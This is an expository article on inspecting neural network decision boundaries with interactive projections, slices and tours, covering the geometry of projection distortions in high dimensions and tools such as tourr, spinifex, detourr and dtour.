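# Interactive projections and slices for inspecting neural network decision boundaries

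## Decision boundaries, projections and slices

Interactive projections and slices are two-dimensional views of a high-dimensional space that a person can turn or move on a screen. Researchers use them to inspect neural network classifiers, particularly to see where a network's prediction changes from one class to another. The points where it changes form a surface called the decision boundary, in a space with one dimension for each number the network takes as input. That space has four dimensions for a small table of measurements and several thousand for a small colour photograph. A screen has two, so any picture of the boundary omits most of the space, and projections and slices omit different parts of it.

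### From scores to a boundary

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. *Visualizing statistical models*, by Wickham, Cook and Hofmann, uses a typical small dataset of 178 wines from three grape varieties, and the classifier predicts a wine's variety from its physical and chemical measurements. An image classifier takes pixel values instead.

A neural network converts input numbers into a label through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its incoming numbers by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input. Its decision boundary therefore consists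 of flat pieces that meet along creases, and with enough pieces it can approximate a curved surface.

The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and f_i(x) stands for the logit of class i at input x. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_m exp(f_m(x)), where the sum runs over all classes m.

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. *IPGuard* (2019) can therefore define the decision boundary by a tie in either logits or probabilities.

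The decision boundary B_ij between classes i and j is the set of inputs x where f_i(x) = f_j(x) and no other class scores higher. The second condition matters when there are three or more classes. If the logits at some point are 1, 1 and 3, the first two classes tie, but the network predicts class 3 on both sides of the tie. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines B_ij by the equality alone, while *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) also requires the tied classes to score higher than all the others. The stricter definition matches a map coloured by predicted class.

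The boundary is defined by one equation, so in a p-dimensional space it generally has p − 1 dimensions. It is a curve in a plane and a surface in three-dimensional space. A neural network's boundary rarely has a usable formula, so people approximate it with points. Wickham and colleagues sample many points from the input space, classify each one, and keep those whose two highest probabilities are nearly equal. The tolerance is hard to set because a loose one gives a thick, blurred boundary and a strict one leaves too few points to show a surface.

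### Input space and activation space

Input space has one dimension for each number the network receives. If the wine classifier receives alcohol, flavonoids, phenols and dilution, the space has 4 dimensions. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which give 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which give 3,072 dimensions.

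A layer's activation space has one dimension for each unit, so a layer with 1,000 units has a 1,000-dimensional activation space regardless of the input's size. Each input is represented by the point whose coordinates are the outputs of those units.

The same boundary can have very different shapes in input space and activation space. Let h be the activations in the last hidden layer, just before the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, f_i = w_i·h + b_i, so two logits tie where (w_i − w_j)·h + (b_i − b_j) = 0. This is the equation of a hyperplane, as the derivation in *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) makes explicit. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in the last hidden layer, however folded it may be in pixel space. But many points in activation space correspond to no input. After a ReLU layer, for example, no input can produce a negative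 coordinate, yet a plane through the space can extend into the negative region.

### Flattening and cutting

In a linear projection to the screen, n sample points form the rows of a table X with p columns, one per dimension. The projection basis A is a matrix with p rows and 2 orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and the two are perpendicular. The product Y = XA has n rows and 2 columns, and each row gives the screen coordinates of one point (notation from Laa, Cook and Valencia, 2019, *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*). For example, in three dimensions, if the columns of A are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the points (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.5, −2) both land at (0.3, 0.5).

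A projection discards the orthogonal space, the p − 2 dimensions perpendicular to the viewing plane. This space has 2 dimensions for the four wine measurements, 782 for MNIST and 3,070 for CIFAR-10.

An exact slice needs no sample points, only the network. It shows the network's predictions on a plane through an input x0, spanned by two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1. The pixel at screen position (s, t) is coloured by the class the network predicts for x0 + s·u + t·v. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses this method to plot predictions around an image on a grid of 41 by 41 positions, for 1,681 predictions in all. It also clips pixel values to the valid range from 0 to 1, which can push points off the plane, so the picture is only approximately a slice where clipping takes effect.

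Let u and v be the columns of A. Slices along these directions through different starting points x0 are parallel planes, offset from one another in the orthogonal space, and a projection collapses them all onto a single plane. A projection is therefore specified by its orientation alone, while a slice also needs a position, which takes p − 2 more numbers (782 for MNIST).

Furnas and Buja (1994) point out in *Prosection views* that projections easily display structure of low dimension, such as a small cluster of points or a thin thread of data. Sections, their word for slices, easily display structure of low codimension, meaning structure with only a few dimensions fewer than the space around it. A decision boundary has codimension 1, so a plane normally cuts it in a curve, which a screen can show directly, whereas its projection typically covers an area. This argument favors slices for viewing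 the boundary and projections mostly for showing where the data lie.

### Why the boundary near one input matters

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that changes the predicted class. It is found by optimisation, which searches for the shortest change that crosses the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had an accuracy of 95.25% on unaltered images, 51.43% against perturbations of length 0.1, 1.91% at length 0.25, and zero at length 0.5. Length here is Euclidean length over all 3,072 numbers in the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 0.25 spread evenly over the image would therefore shift each value by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the usual 256-level scale. The perturbations come from only 100 test images, so the decimals mean little, but the large drop in accuracy is clear.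 A second network, whose training included adversarial examples, had a lower accuracy on unaltered images, 90.83%, but still had 79.93% at length 0.25.

Someone checking a model often wants to know how much an input would have to change before its prediction flipped. Test accuracy doesn't measure this because it is an average over many inputs, and a high confidence score is not much better. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, which is the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the other classes, from the margin, which is the distance in input space from the input to the decision boundary. If the logits change steeply, an input can have a large logit margin and still be very close to the boundary.

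Computing the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is intractable for deep networks, as Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, so people use approximate searches. A successful search finds a single point on the boundary, and the distance to that point is an upper limit because the search may have missed a closer one. To learn which class lies across the boundary in other directions, or whether the boundary bends towards or away from the input, one has to look at a region.

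### A ball inside a shell

A three-dimensional example shows how projections and slices each display a boundary. Class 1 fills a ball of radius 1, and class 2 fills the shell around it, from radius 1 to radius 2. If |x| is the distance of a point x from the centre, a classifier with logits f_1(x) = 1 − |x|² and f_2(x) = 0 separates the classes perfectly. The logits are equal where |x| = 1, so the boundary is a sphere of radius 1.

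If 8,000 points are scattered evenly through the whole solid and projected, about 1,000 of them belong to class 1, because the ball takes up an eighth of the volume. These land in a disc of radius 1 in the middle of the screen. About 1,800 points of class 2 land in the same disc, from the parts of the shell in front of the ball and behind it. The solid looks the same from all sides, so rotating it does not remove the overlap. A viewer would see the two classes mixed in the middle and could easily conclude that the classifier fails there, although it makes no mistakes.

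The slices use u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and x0 = (0, 0, c), where c is the height of the plane above the centre. On this plane |x|² = s² + t² + c², and the logits are equal where s² + t² = 1 − c². With c = 0 the slice shows a circle of radius 1. With c = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.36 and the circle has radius 0.6. With c = 1.1 the right-hand side is negative, so the slice has no boundary and shows only class 2.

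Projections can make points at different depths overlap, while a slice shows only the part of the space it cuts through. All three slices are correct, but someone who saw only the second would think the ball smaller than it is, and someone who saw only the third would have no reason to suspect that class 1 existed.

The same effect occurs with small tables of real measurements. Laa and colleagues looked at a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network, with three of the wine variables as input. The boundary around one variety was roughly spherical, which they could not see in projection but could see when they displayed only the sample points close to a plane.

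With hundreds of dimensions the choice of plane counts for far more. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a ReLU network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. On 20 million random test points they observed no errors. They then cut planes through the common centre:

| Directions that span the plane | What the slice showed |
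|---|---|
| Two random directions | A boundary close to the ideal circle between the two spheres |
| One random, one towards an adversarial example | A badly warped boundary, with points more than 2 from the centre assigned to the inner sphere |
| Two perpendicular adversarial directions | The whole circle cut from the outer sphere on the wrong side of the boundary |

The last slice exaggerates how common errors are, because the region it passes through takes up a minute share of the volume. The first slice misleads in the other direction. Points on the inner sphere were on average only 0.18 from the nearest error that the search found, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The spheres are synthetic data, chosen because the right answer is known everywhere. With photographs, there is no such ideal circle to compare a slice with.

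Wickham and colleagues compare looking at high-dimensional data to picking up a solid object and turning it over to learn its shape. In the ball-and-shell case, a person who slides the plane from height 0 to height 1.1 sees the circle shrink and vanish, and can infer that the boundary closes over the top. Nobody can try every plane in 784 dimensions, but a movable view lets a person check whether a shape persists when the angle or position changes, which is impossible with a single fixed picture.

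## Steering a linear projection: grand, guided and manual tours

A program turns a projection by changing the projection basis A slightly, recomputing the screen coordinates Y = XA and redrawing the points. If the steps are small and quick enough, a viewer sees the points move and can follow each one from view to view. Such a sequence is a tour. Hart and Wang (2023), in *Taking the Scenic Route*, describe how most tour programs produce one:

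1. The program chooses a target basis.
2. It interpolates, which means that it computes a series of bases leading from the current one to the target.
3. It projects the data with each basis in the series.
4. It draws each projection as one frame, and when it reaches the target it chooses another.

Asimov and Buja (1994) write in *The Grand Tour via Geodesic Interpolation of 2-frames* that the eye perceives motion at about ten frames a second and that flicker disappears at 24 or more. The target projections can be chosen at random, by a formula that scores projections, or by the user with a mouse.

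### Random and guided targets

Manual steering came first, with PRIM-9, a system at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center that let a user rotate data about the coordinate axes (Fisherkeller, Friedman and Tukey, 1974). Nobody can steer through all possible projections this way. Daniel Asimov, who worked at the same laboratory, automated the steering. *The Grand Tour* (Asimov, 1983), a preprint that appeared in a journal in 1985, defines a grand tour as a sequence of planes that is dense in the set of all planes. For any plane and any tolerance, such a sequence eventually comes within that tolerance of the plane.

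Asimov also wanted the sequence to become dense quickly, to visit all kinds of view equally often, and to move smoothly along a nearly straight path so that a person could follow it. These aims conflict. Planes drawn independently at random cover the space evenly, but consecutive views have no visible connection. Asimov's torus method multiplies rotations in the coordinate planes, with angles that grow at rates chosen so the combination never repeats. It can move smoothly, but it spends more time on some views than on others. Asimov and Buja describe a version that combines even coverage with smooth motion by drawing target planes at random and moving smoothly between them.

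A guided tour picks targets that score well on an index, a formula that assigns a number to each projection. The holes index is high when few points lie in the middle of the projection, the central mass index when many do, and the lda index when points with different labels form well-separated groups. The manual for the R package tourr, ggobi's *Tour Methods for Multivariate Data Visualisation*, also lists an index for finding observations outside a chosen ellipse. *Visual Diagnostics for Constrained Optimisation with Application to Guided Tours* (2021) explains that the search starts from a random basis and repeatedly looks for one with a higher index value, and that the tour interpolates between successive bases. The search may stop at a projection that scores higher than its neighbours but is not the best overall.

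These indices are computed only from the points and, for lda, their labels, so the network does not affect the tour's path unless the labels are its own predictions. A guided tour with the lda index moves toward a view where the labelled groups look separate, regardless of where the decision boundary lies.

*A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization* (Lee, Cook and colleagues, 2021) lists two more kinds of tour. A local tour moves back and forth between one view and random nearby planes, so a viewer can check whether a gap or cluster remains visible after a small tilt. A little tour uses the original variables as its targets, so it passes through views that plot one variable against another.

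### The distance between two planes

A tour program needs a measure of how far apart two viewing planes are. Two principal angles describe how two planes through the origin are related. The first is the smallest angle between a line in one plane and a line in the other. The second is the angle between two other lines, one in each plane, each perpendicular to the line in its plane that forms the first angle.

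To compute them from the bases F_a and F_z, one forms the 2-by-2 matrix F_a'F_z, where the prime means that rows and columns change places. Its singular values σ_1 and σ_2, the factors by which the matrix stretches lengths along its two main directions, are the cosines of the principal angles τ_1 and τ_2. The distance is then

d(F_a, F_z) = √(τ_1² + τ_2²), with τ_i = arccos(σ_i).

Asimov and Buja use this definition, while Asimov's earlier paper took the larger angle alone.

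If the data have four variables, the view of variables 1 and 2 shares one axis with the view of variables 1 and 3. The singular values are therefore 1 and 0, the angles are 0° and 90°, and the distance is π/2, or about 1.57. The view of variables 3 and 4 shares no axis with the view of variables 1 and 2, so both angles are 90° and the distance is about 2.22, the largest possible. Rotating a view on the screen doesn't change its plane, so both singular values are 1 and the distance between the original and rotated views is zero.

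The angles also help estimate how much a grand tour can cover. Asimov gives the probability density of the two angles between random planes in p dimensions. From this density one can calculate a minimum number of planes that a tour must show before every possible plane is within 10° of one of them, measured by the larger angle. The minimum is about 3,260 planes in four dimensions and more than 12 trillion in ten, which would take over 12,000 years to show at 30 frames a second. A grand tour of more than a few variables therefore shows only a small sample of the possible views, and a viewer who has seen no overlap between two classes cannot rule it out.

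### Moving without spin

Averaging the entries of two bases is the simplest way to move between them, but the result is usually not orthonormal, which distorts the picture. For example, halfway between a view of variables 1 and 2 and a view of variables 1 and 3, the averaged second column would be (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), whose length is 0.71. The picture would shrink vertically by 29% and then grow back, although the data had not changed.

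Geodesic interpolation follows the shortest path from one plane to the other. Let u_1 and u_2 be unit vectors along the lines in the starting plane that define the principal angles, and v_1 and v_2 the matching vectors in the target plane. The program rotates u_1 towards v_1 and u_2 towards v_2, each through the same fraction t of its angle:

u_i(t) = cos(tτ_i)·u_i + sin(tτ_i)·w_i, as t goes from 0 to 1.

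Here w_i is the unit vector perpendicular to u_i in the direction of v_i. The program applies the same rotation to the basis on the screen. In the example, the first column stays at (1, 0, 0, 0). Halfway through the rotation, the second column is (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0), which has length 1.

The vectors w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular to the whole starting plane, so the plane tilts without spinning within itself. Spin would move the points on the screen without showing any new direction in the data, and the viewer would have to distinguish this movement from movement caused by tilt. Lee and colleagues therefore describe geodesic interpolation as a way of stabilising the view.

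The drawback is that the user cannot choose how the target plane is rotated on screen, because that depends on the starting basis. Asimov and Buja point out that a user who returns to a saved view may find it rotated and fail to recognise it, and that a plot of two original variables will probably appear with oblique axes. They therefore also derived the shortest path between two bases, which fixes the final orientation but allows some spin. Laa and Cook (2023), in *New tour methods for visualizing high-dimensional data*, prefer interpolation between planes for viewing, but say that interpolation between bases is necessary in guided tours whose index changes when the picture is rotated.

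### Dragging one variable

In a manual tour the user changes how much one variable contributes to the view. The screen shows each variable m as a line from the centre of a circle to the point (a_m1, a_m2), which is row m of the basis A. The end of the line is a handle. A variable lies entirely in the viewing plane when its handle is on the rim, and contributes nothing when its handle is at the centre.

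The difficulty is that nobody can change one row of A in isolation, because the columns must stay orthonormal. Cook and Buja (1997), in *Manual controls for high-dimensional data projections*, solved this with a three-dimensional manipulation space. Spyrison and Cook (2020), in *spinifex*, set out the construction as follows:

1. Take the unit vector e along variable m, which has a 1 in position m and zeros elsewhere.
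2. Subtract the parts of e that lie along the two columns of A, and scale the remainder to length 1. This gives a third direction, perpendicular to the screen.
3. Rotate the three-dimensional space spanned by the two columns and the new direction until the handle of variable m is in the wanted place.
4. Use the two directions that now face the screen as the new basis.

Suppose that p = 4, the view shows variables 1 and 2, and the user wants the handle of variable 3 at (0.6, 0). The axis of variable 3 is already perpendicular to the view, so it serves as the third direction unchanged. Rotating the horizontal axis 36.9° toward it gives variable 3 a horizontal coefficient of 0.6. The columns of A become (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The handle of variable 1 shortens from 1 to 0.8 because each column must have length 1.

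Spyrison and Cook's R package, spinifex, turns this into an animation. It keeps the handle's direction fixed and rotates the variable fully into view, then fully out, then back to where it started. They tried it on six body measurements of 74 flea beetles from three species. A guided tour with the holes index had found a view with three separate clusters. When they rotated out a measurement named aede2, two of the clusters overlapped, and they concluded that aede2 is important for distinguishing those species. The test concerns only that view, and another projection might separate the same beetles without aede2 if a different measurement carries similar information.

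Their second example uses particle physics data, which they first reduced to principal components, directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Components 2 and 6 contributed similarly to the starting view, but rotating each one changed the clusters in quite different ways. A handle's length therefore shows how much a variable contributes to the current view, but the user has to move the handle to see how much the visible structure depends on that variable.

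Laa, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours*, argue that the manipulation space complicates the algorithm and is hard to extend to displays with more than two dimensions. Their method instead overwrites row m of A with the cursor's position, then uses Gram-Schmidt to make the columns orthonormal again. Gram-Schmidt scales the first column to length 1, subtracts from the second column the part that lies along the first, and scales what remains to length 1.

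In the same example, overwriting row 3 with (0.6, 0) gives the columns (1, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Dividing the first column by its length, √(1 + 0.36) ≈ 1.17, gives (0.86, 0, 0.51, 0), and the second column needs no change. The handle therefore lands at about (0.51, 0), short of the cursor. A real drag consists of many small movements, which reduces the error. Six equal steps from 0 to 0.6 leave the handle at about 0.56, and finer steps bring it closer to the cursor.

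Gram-Schmidt also treats the two screen directions differently. If the cursor jumps to (0.6, 0.6), the dragged handle lands at about (0.51, 0.39), because the procedure keeps the direction of the first column and adjusts only the second to make the two perpendicular. The handle of variable 1, which the user did not drag, moves from (1, 0) to (0.86, −0.24). Laa and colleagues describe such changes in the other variables as uncontrolled, but consider the mismatch between cursor and handle mostly imperceptible.

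Their appendix gives several refinements for users who want the exact position. One sets row m aside, orthonormalises the remaining rows, puts row m back and adjusts the second column. As printed, this method does not work for the example here. The first column is again (1, 0, 0.6, 0), and the adjustment to the second column is zero because it depends on the product of 0.6 and 0.

A second refinement does give the exact position. It extends A to a p-by-p matrix whose first two columns are A and whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The new row 3 starts with the wanted values 0.6 and 0, and its third entry is √(1 − 0.6² − 0²) = 0.8, which gives the row length 1. Gram-Schmidt then runs over the rows, starting with row 3, which therefore stays unchanged. The first two columns become (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), the same basis that the manipulation space gave. One version fills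 the other rows' entries outside A with random numbers, which makes the view jump, so Laa and colleagues suggest leaving those entries unchanged before the orthonormalisation.

They tried the controls on classifiers that use four body measurements to distinguish three penguin species. A tour draws only points, so they first had each model predict the species at every point of a dense grid through the four-dimensional space, and coloured the points by prediction. The models, neither of which is a neural network, were a linear discriminant analysis, which has flat boundaries, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each split the data on one variable at a time. They dragged the axes until they found a view in which the forest's regions looked like blocks. They then saved that basis and applied it to the linear model, so that both could be compared fairly from the same angle.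 The linear model's regions had straight, oblique edges. The program also has controls for moving a slice through the same grid.

### dtour and other tour software

A user who drags axes from a random starting view may take a long time to find an informative one, and an animation along a fixed path shows only one view at a time. *dtour* (May 2026) combines dragging and animation in a program that runs in a web browser. It opens with a scatterplot surrounded by a ring of small previews. Each preview shows the data in one keyframe, a projection computed in advance. Clicking a preview moves the scatterplot smoothly to that keyframe.

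A circular slider runs through the keyframes in a closed loop, and the user can scrub in either direction, scroll or press play. The ring's segments are thin where consecutive keyframes are far apart. In manual mode, each variable has a draggable handle, and the program makes the basis orthonormal again after each movement. The program also offers a random grand tour. The paper uses "guided tour" for any path through precomputed keyframes, whereas elsewhere the term usually implies targets chosen using an index.

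One of its examples uses measurements of nine proteins in each of 346,000 immune cells. During playback, the user selects the regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses, and then switches to manual mode. Dragging the axis for the protein ICOS separates the cells with high levels of it from those with low levels. In this example there are only nine axes to drag, and the user knows what each one means.

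Between keyframes *dtour* uses a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through every keyframe. If P_0, P_1, P_2 and P_3 are four consecutive bases, the program computes each entry of the basis between P_1 and P_2 as

½[2P_1 + (P_2 − P_0)t + (2P_0 − 5P_1 + 4P_2 − P_3)t² + (3P_1 − P_0 − 3P_2 + P_3)t³],

and then applies Gram-Schmidt, since the blended matrix is generally not orthonormal. A chain of geodesics would change direction abruptly at each keyframe, and the spline avoids this.

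However, the spline does not follow the shortest path, or geodesic, between keyframes. In a loop of three keyframes that show variables 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 4, a geodesic would give the second column as (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) halfway between the first two. The spline gives (0, 0.70, 0.70, −0.16), so the view contains a little of variable 4 although neither neighbouring keyframe does. The view is still a true projection of the data, but to find out which variables produced a pattern, a user should read the handles at that moment rather than those of the nearest preview.

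The program samples eight points inside each segment, adds up the distances d between them and stores the totals in a table, so that equal movements of the slider produce equal changes of plane. Rotation within a plane has a d of zero, so it gets no extra time between keyframes.

On an Apple M1 Max laptop, the program ran at 60 frames a second or more with up to 5 million points, at 40 with 10 million and at 25 with 20 million. The last rate is just above the one at which Asimov and Buja say flicker disappears. Speed also depends on the number of variables, because computing Y = XA takes 2np multiplications per frame. Data with 784 variables therefore need 87 times as many multiplications as data with nine.

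dtour displays points and has no built-in link to a classifier. It can colour them by a label, so someone who wants to see a network's predictions can compute them beforehand and load them as labels. Turning the view does not run the network at any new input, and the empty space between points stays empty.

Three older R packages offer different features. tourr has the widest choice of tours and includes a version of Laa and colleagues' manual controls. spinifex adds animation of a single variable. detourr, by Hart and Wang, plays paths from tourr in a browser, where the user can scrub along a timeline and select points.

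| Program | How the user steers | Display |
|---|---|---|
| tourr | Chooses a kind of tour and watches it | R's own graphics, with limited speed and interaction |
| spinifex | Picks one variable to rotate in, out and back | Animation for a web page or an image file |
| detourr | Scrubs along a path computed beforehand in R | Browser, for 100,000 points or more |
| dtour | Clicks previews, scrubs, or drags any axis | Browser, 25 frames a second at 20 million points |

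Hart and Wang made the remark about tourr's speed, and they wrote detourr to improve on it. Their detailed timings use far fewer than 100,000 points. With 10,000 points in eight dimensions, a 2019 laptop played the tour at 30 frames a second with its processor idle 90% of the time.

### When the axes are pixels

The dragging examples so far have four to nine axes. With a handle for each of MNIST's 784 pixels or CIFAR-10's 3,072 numbers, dragging loses most of its use because the handles are short and crowded around the centre. Both columns of A have length 1, so the squared handle lengths always add up to 2. The root mean square length is therefore √(2/784), or about 0.05, for MNIST and about 0.025 for CIFAR-10. If the circle on the screen has a radius of 300 pixels, a typical handle is about 15 pixels long for MNIST and under 8 for CIFAR-10.

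Moving one of them also accomplishes little. Removing a handle of length 0.05 tilts the viewing plane by less than 3°. Dragging it out to the rim has a large effect, but then one screen axis plots only the brightness of a single pixel. Features a person might want to vary, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of a stroke, involve many pixels changing together. Building such a direction by hand would take dozens of drags, each of which rescales the pixels already set.

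The penguin method has a similar problem. A grid with ten values per variable has 10,000 points in four dimensions, but 10^784 points for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. In practice, a tour of images can colour only collected or generated images, and it doesn't show the network's predictions elsewhere.

The usual remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before the tour begins. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) describes doing this with principal components. In Hart and Wang's tour of MNIST, a neural network first converts each image's pixels into 8 or 32 numbers, placing similar digits close together, and the tour then rotates that smaller space.

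Reduction makes the number of handles manageable but discards information that steering cannot recover. In one of Hart and Wang's datasets, with 56 variables, the first six principal components account for about 55% of the variance, so a tour of those six omits the directions containing the other 45%. If a network's prediction flips along one of the omitted directions, no frame shows the boundary, and two inputs on either side of it along that direction project to the same point in every frame.

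Handles are also harder to interpret after dimensionality reduction, because each component mixes all the original pixels and seldom corresponds to anything a person would name. A classifier's outputs are easier to interpret as axes. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 has only ten logits, each for a known class.

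## What linear projections hide and what they invent

A tour changes the viewing plane, but every frame is a linear projection and distorts the data in the same few ways. Projection can hide a gap between two classes, and a search through many projections can find a gap that exists only by chance. The causes are geometric, so a user can calculate the size of each effect in a given view.

### Overlap across the boundary

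Points on opposite sides of a decision boundary can project to the same spot on the screen. Let w be the boundary normal, scaled to length 1. Two points on a line along w, each δ from the boundary on opposite sides, are 2δ apart in the full space and 2δ|A'w| apart on the screen. The factor |A'w| is the cosine of the angle θ between the normal and the viewing plane. When θ is 0°, a flat boundary appears edge-on, as a line with one class on each side. When θ is 90°, the two points coincide.

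Suppose the points follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve of the same width in every direction), a flat boundary passes through their centre, and colours show the predicted class. If the boundary's normal makes an angle θ with the projection plane, the best straight line on the screen leaves a share θ/180° of the points on the wrong side. That is 17% at 30°, 25% at 45° and 33% at 60°, although the boundary separates the colours perfectly in the original space.

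A curved boundary has different normals at different points, so no single plane shows all of it edge-on. The ball inside a shell is an extreme case. Laa and colleagues found a milder case in a support vector machine with five wine variables. The boundary between classes looked almost linear in projection, but viewing only the sample points close to a plane through the middle of the data showed that it was curved there.

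For a neural network, a program can compute the unit normal w at a boundary point by scaling the gradient of f_i − f_j to length 1, then report |A'w| for the current view. For two points that touch on the screen, computing their distance in the full space is enough. If that distance is large, the projection caused the overlap.

### Contraction

If nobody chose the viewing plane with a particular vector in mind, it usually contains very little of that vector. Take a vector of length 1 in p dimensions and a set of p perpendicular axes with a random orientation. The squared coordinates of the vector along these axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras. No axis is special, so each squared coordinate has the same mean, which must be 1/p. Projecting onto a random d-dimensional subspace keeps d of the coordinates, so the mean squared length of the projection is

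E(|projection|²) = d/p.

Projecting data from p dimensions onto a random d-dimensional plane shrinks lengths to about √(d/p) of their original size. On a two-dimensional screen, this is 71% for four wine measurements, 5% for MNIST's 784 pixels and 2.6% for CIFAR-10's 3,072 color values. The derivation assumes nothing about the data.

For a boundary normal in 784 dimensions, a factor of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 87° between the normal and the projection plane. In the Gaussian example above, the best line on the screen would then leave 48% of the points on the wrong side, barely better than guessing. An adversarial perturbation of length 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image would typically be 0.006 long on the screen.

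Magnifying the whole picture by √(p/2) corrects the average length but not the variation between individual lengths. The probability that a unit vector's projection onto a random plane is longer than ℓ is (1 − ℓ²)^((p−2)/2). In 784 dimensions, one plane in ten preserves less than 1.6% of a given vector's length, and one in ten preserves more than 7.7%. Two pairs of images that are equally far apart in the original space can therefore easily appear at very different distances in the projection.

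The display scale can make contraction harder to notice. By default, Hart and Wang's detourr scales the data so that the point farthest from the origin is at distance 1. In a random view of 784 dimensions, even that point would typically land about 0.05 from the middle. A user who zooms in until the points fill the window no longer sees how much they have shrunk. A program can show the ratio of screen distance to full distance for any selected pair. A ratio near 1 means the view shows almost all of the difference between the two points, and a ratio near √(2/p) means it shows about as much as a random plane would.

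### Crowding at the centre

Points in a high-dimensional ball mostly lie near its surface, but their projections pile up in the middle of the screen. Laa, Cook and Lee (2020), in *Burning sage*, explain this with points spread evenly through a p-dimensional ball of radius R. All the points of the ball that land on one screen position, at distance r from the centre, form a smaller ball in the orthogonal space. That ball has p − 2 dimensions and radius √(R² − r²), so its volume is proportional to (R² − r²)^((p−2)/2). When p is large, this volume falls steeply as r grows. Adding it up over a disc of radius r gives the share of points that land in the disc:

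v(r) = 1 − (1 − (r/R)²)^(p/2).

In the full space, the share within distance r of the centre is (r/R)^p. At half the radius the two shares are:

| Dimensions p | Within R/2 in the full space | Within R/2 on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 76% |
| 100 | Practically none | More than 99.9999% |

In ten or more dimensions, a point near the middle of a projection is seldom near the middle of the data. A class that appears in the centre, surrounded by the others, may be as far from the middle of the data as they are.

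The effect also occurs with high-dimensional cubes. *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) projects binary data, whose points are corners of such a cube, onto principal components. Many corners land near the origin and overlap, although all corners are equally far from the cube's centre.

Laa, Cook and Lee's remedy is the sage tour, which moves each projected point outwards along its own radius, from r to

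r_new = R·√(1 − (1 − (r/R)²)^(p/2)).

With this correction, equal volumes in the ball fill equal areas on the screen. The correction magnifies distances by about √(p/2) near the centre, which cancels the typical contraction, and compresses them farther out. With p = 10 and R = 1, a point at radius 0.1 moves to 0.22 and a point at 0.5 moves to 0.87, so the outer half of the original radius takes up only about the last eighth of the displayed radius.

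The correction also bends straight lines. On a vertical line 0.3 to the right of the centre in the same example, the point nearest the centre moves from (0.3, 0) to (0.61, 0), while (0.3, 0.6) moves to (0.44, 0.87). A flat boundary that appears straight in an ordinary projection would look curved in the sage display, so a user should judge straightness with the correction off.

The user can multiply p by a factor γ when the data have already been reduced to fewer dimensions. The user can also set R below the largest distance in the data, and the program then draws any projected point beyond R at the edge. Laa and colleagues tried the method with γ = 2 on 784-pixel drawings of bananas, cacti and crabs, reduced to five principal components that capture about 20% of the variation. In the ordinary tour, other drawings covered the cacti in the middle of the plot. In the sage tour, the centres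 of the three classes were easier to tell apart, and the bananas split into two subgroups.

They judged the improvement by eye, and a different γ would have changed how wide the gaps looked. The correction does not separate every pair of groups. On gene measurements from mouse retina cells, with γ set to 3, two of three similar-looking clusters remained mixed in most frames, so they concluded that these two might be a single cluster. Hart and Wang have since extended the correction to three-dimensional displays. A simpler check, which moves no points, is to colour each point by its distance from the centre in the full space.

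### Why most views look alike

The density of the projected ball, (1 − (r/R)²)^((p−2)/2), approaches a Gaussian shape as p grows. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, showed that under suitable conditions, most projections of a much wider range of data are also approximately Gaussian. "Most" refers to projections chosen at random, with all orientations equally likely.

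Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, state the conditions for two points x and y drawn independently from the data. As p grows,

|x|²/p → 1 and x·y/p → 0.

Diaconis and Freedman showed that most projections of high-dimensional data look like a single round Gaussian cloud if nearly all points are about equally far from the origin and nearly all pairs of points are almost perpendicular as seen from it. Dümbgen and Zerial proved that these conditions are also necessary. If the distances vary but the pairs are still almost perpendicular, most projections look like a mixture of round Gaussian clouds of different widths with the same centre, so they show no separate clusters either.

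A linear projection can make two well-separated classes look like a single cloud. Suppose each class is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of 784 dimensions, and their centres are 10 apart. The best flat boundary in the full space misclassifies about one point in 3.5 million. When the data are projected onto a typical random plane, the centres are only 0.5 apart, and the best line misclassifies 40% of points.

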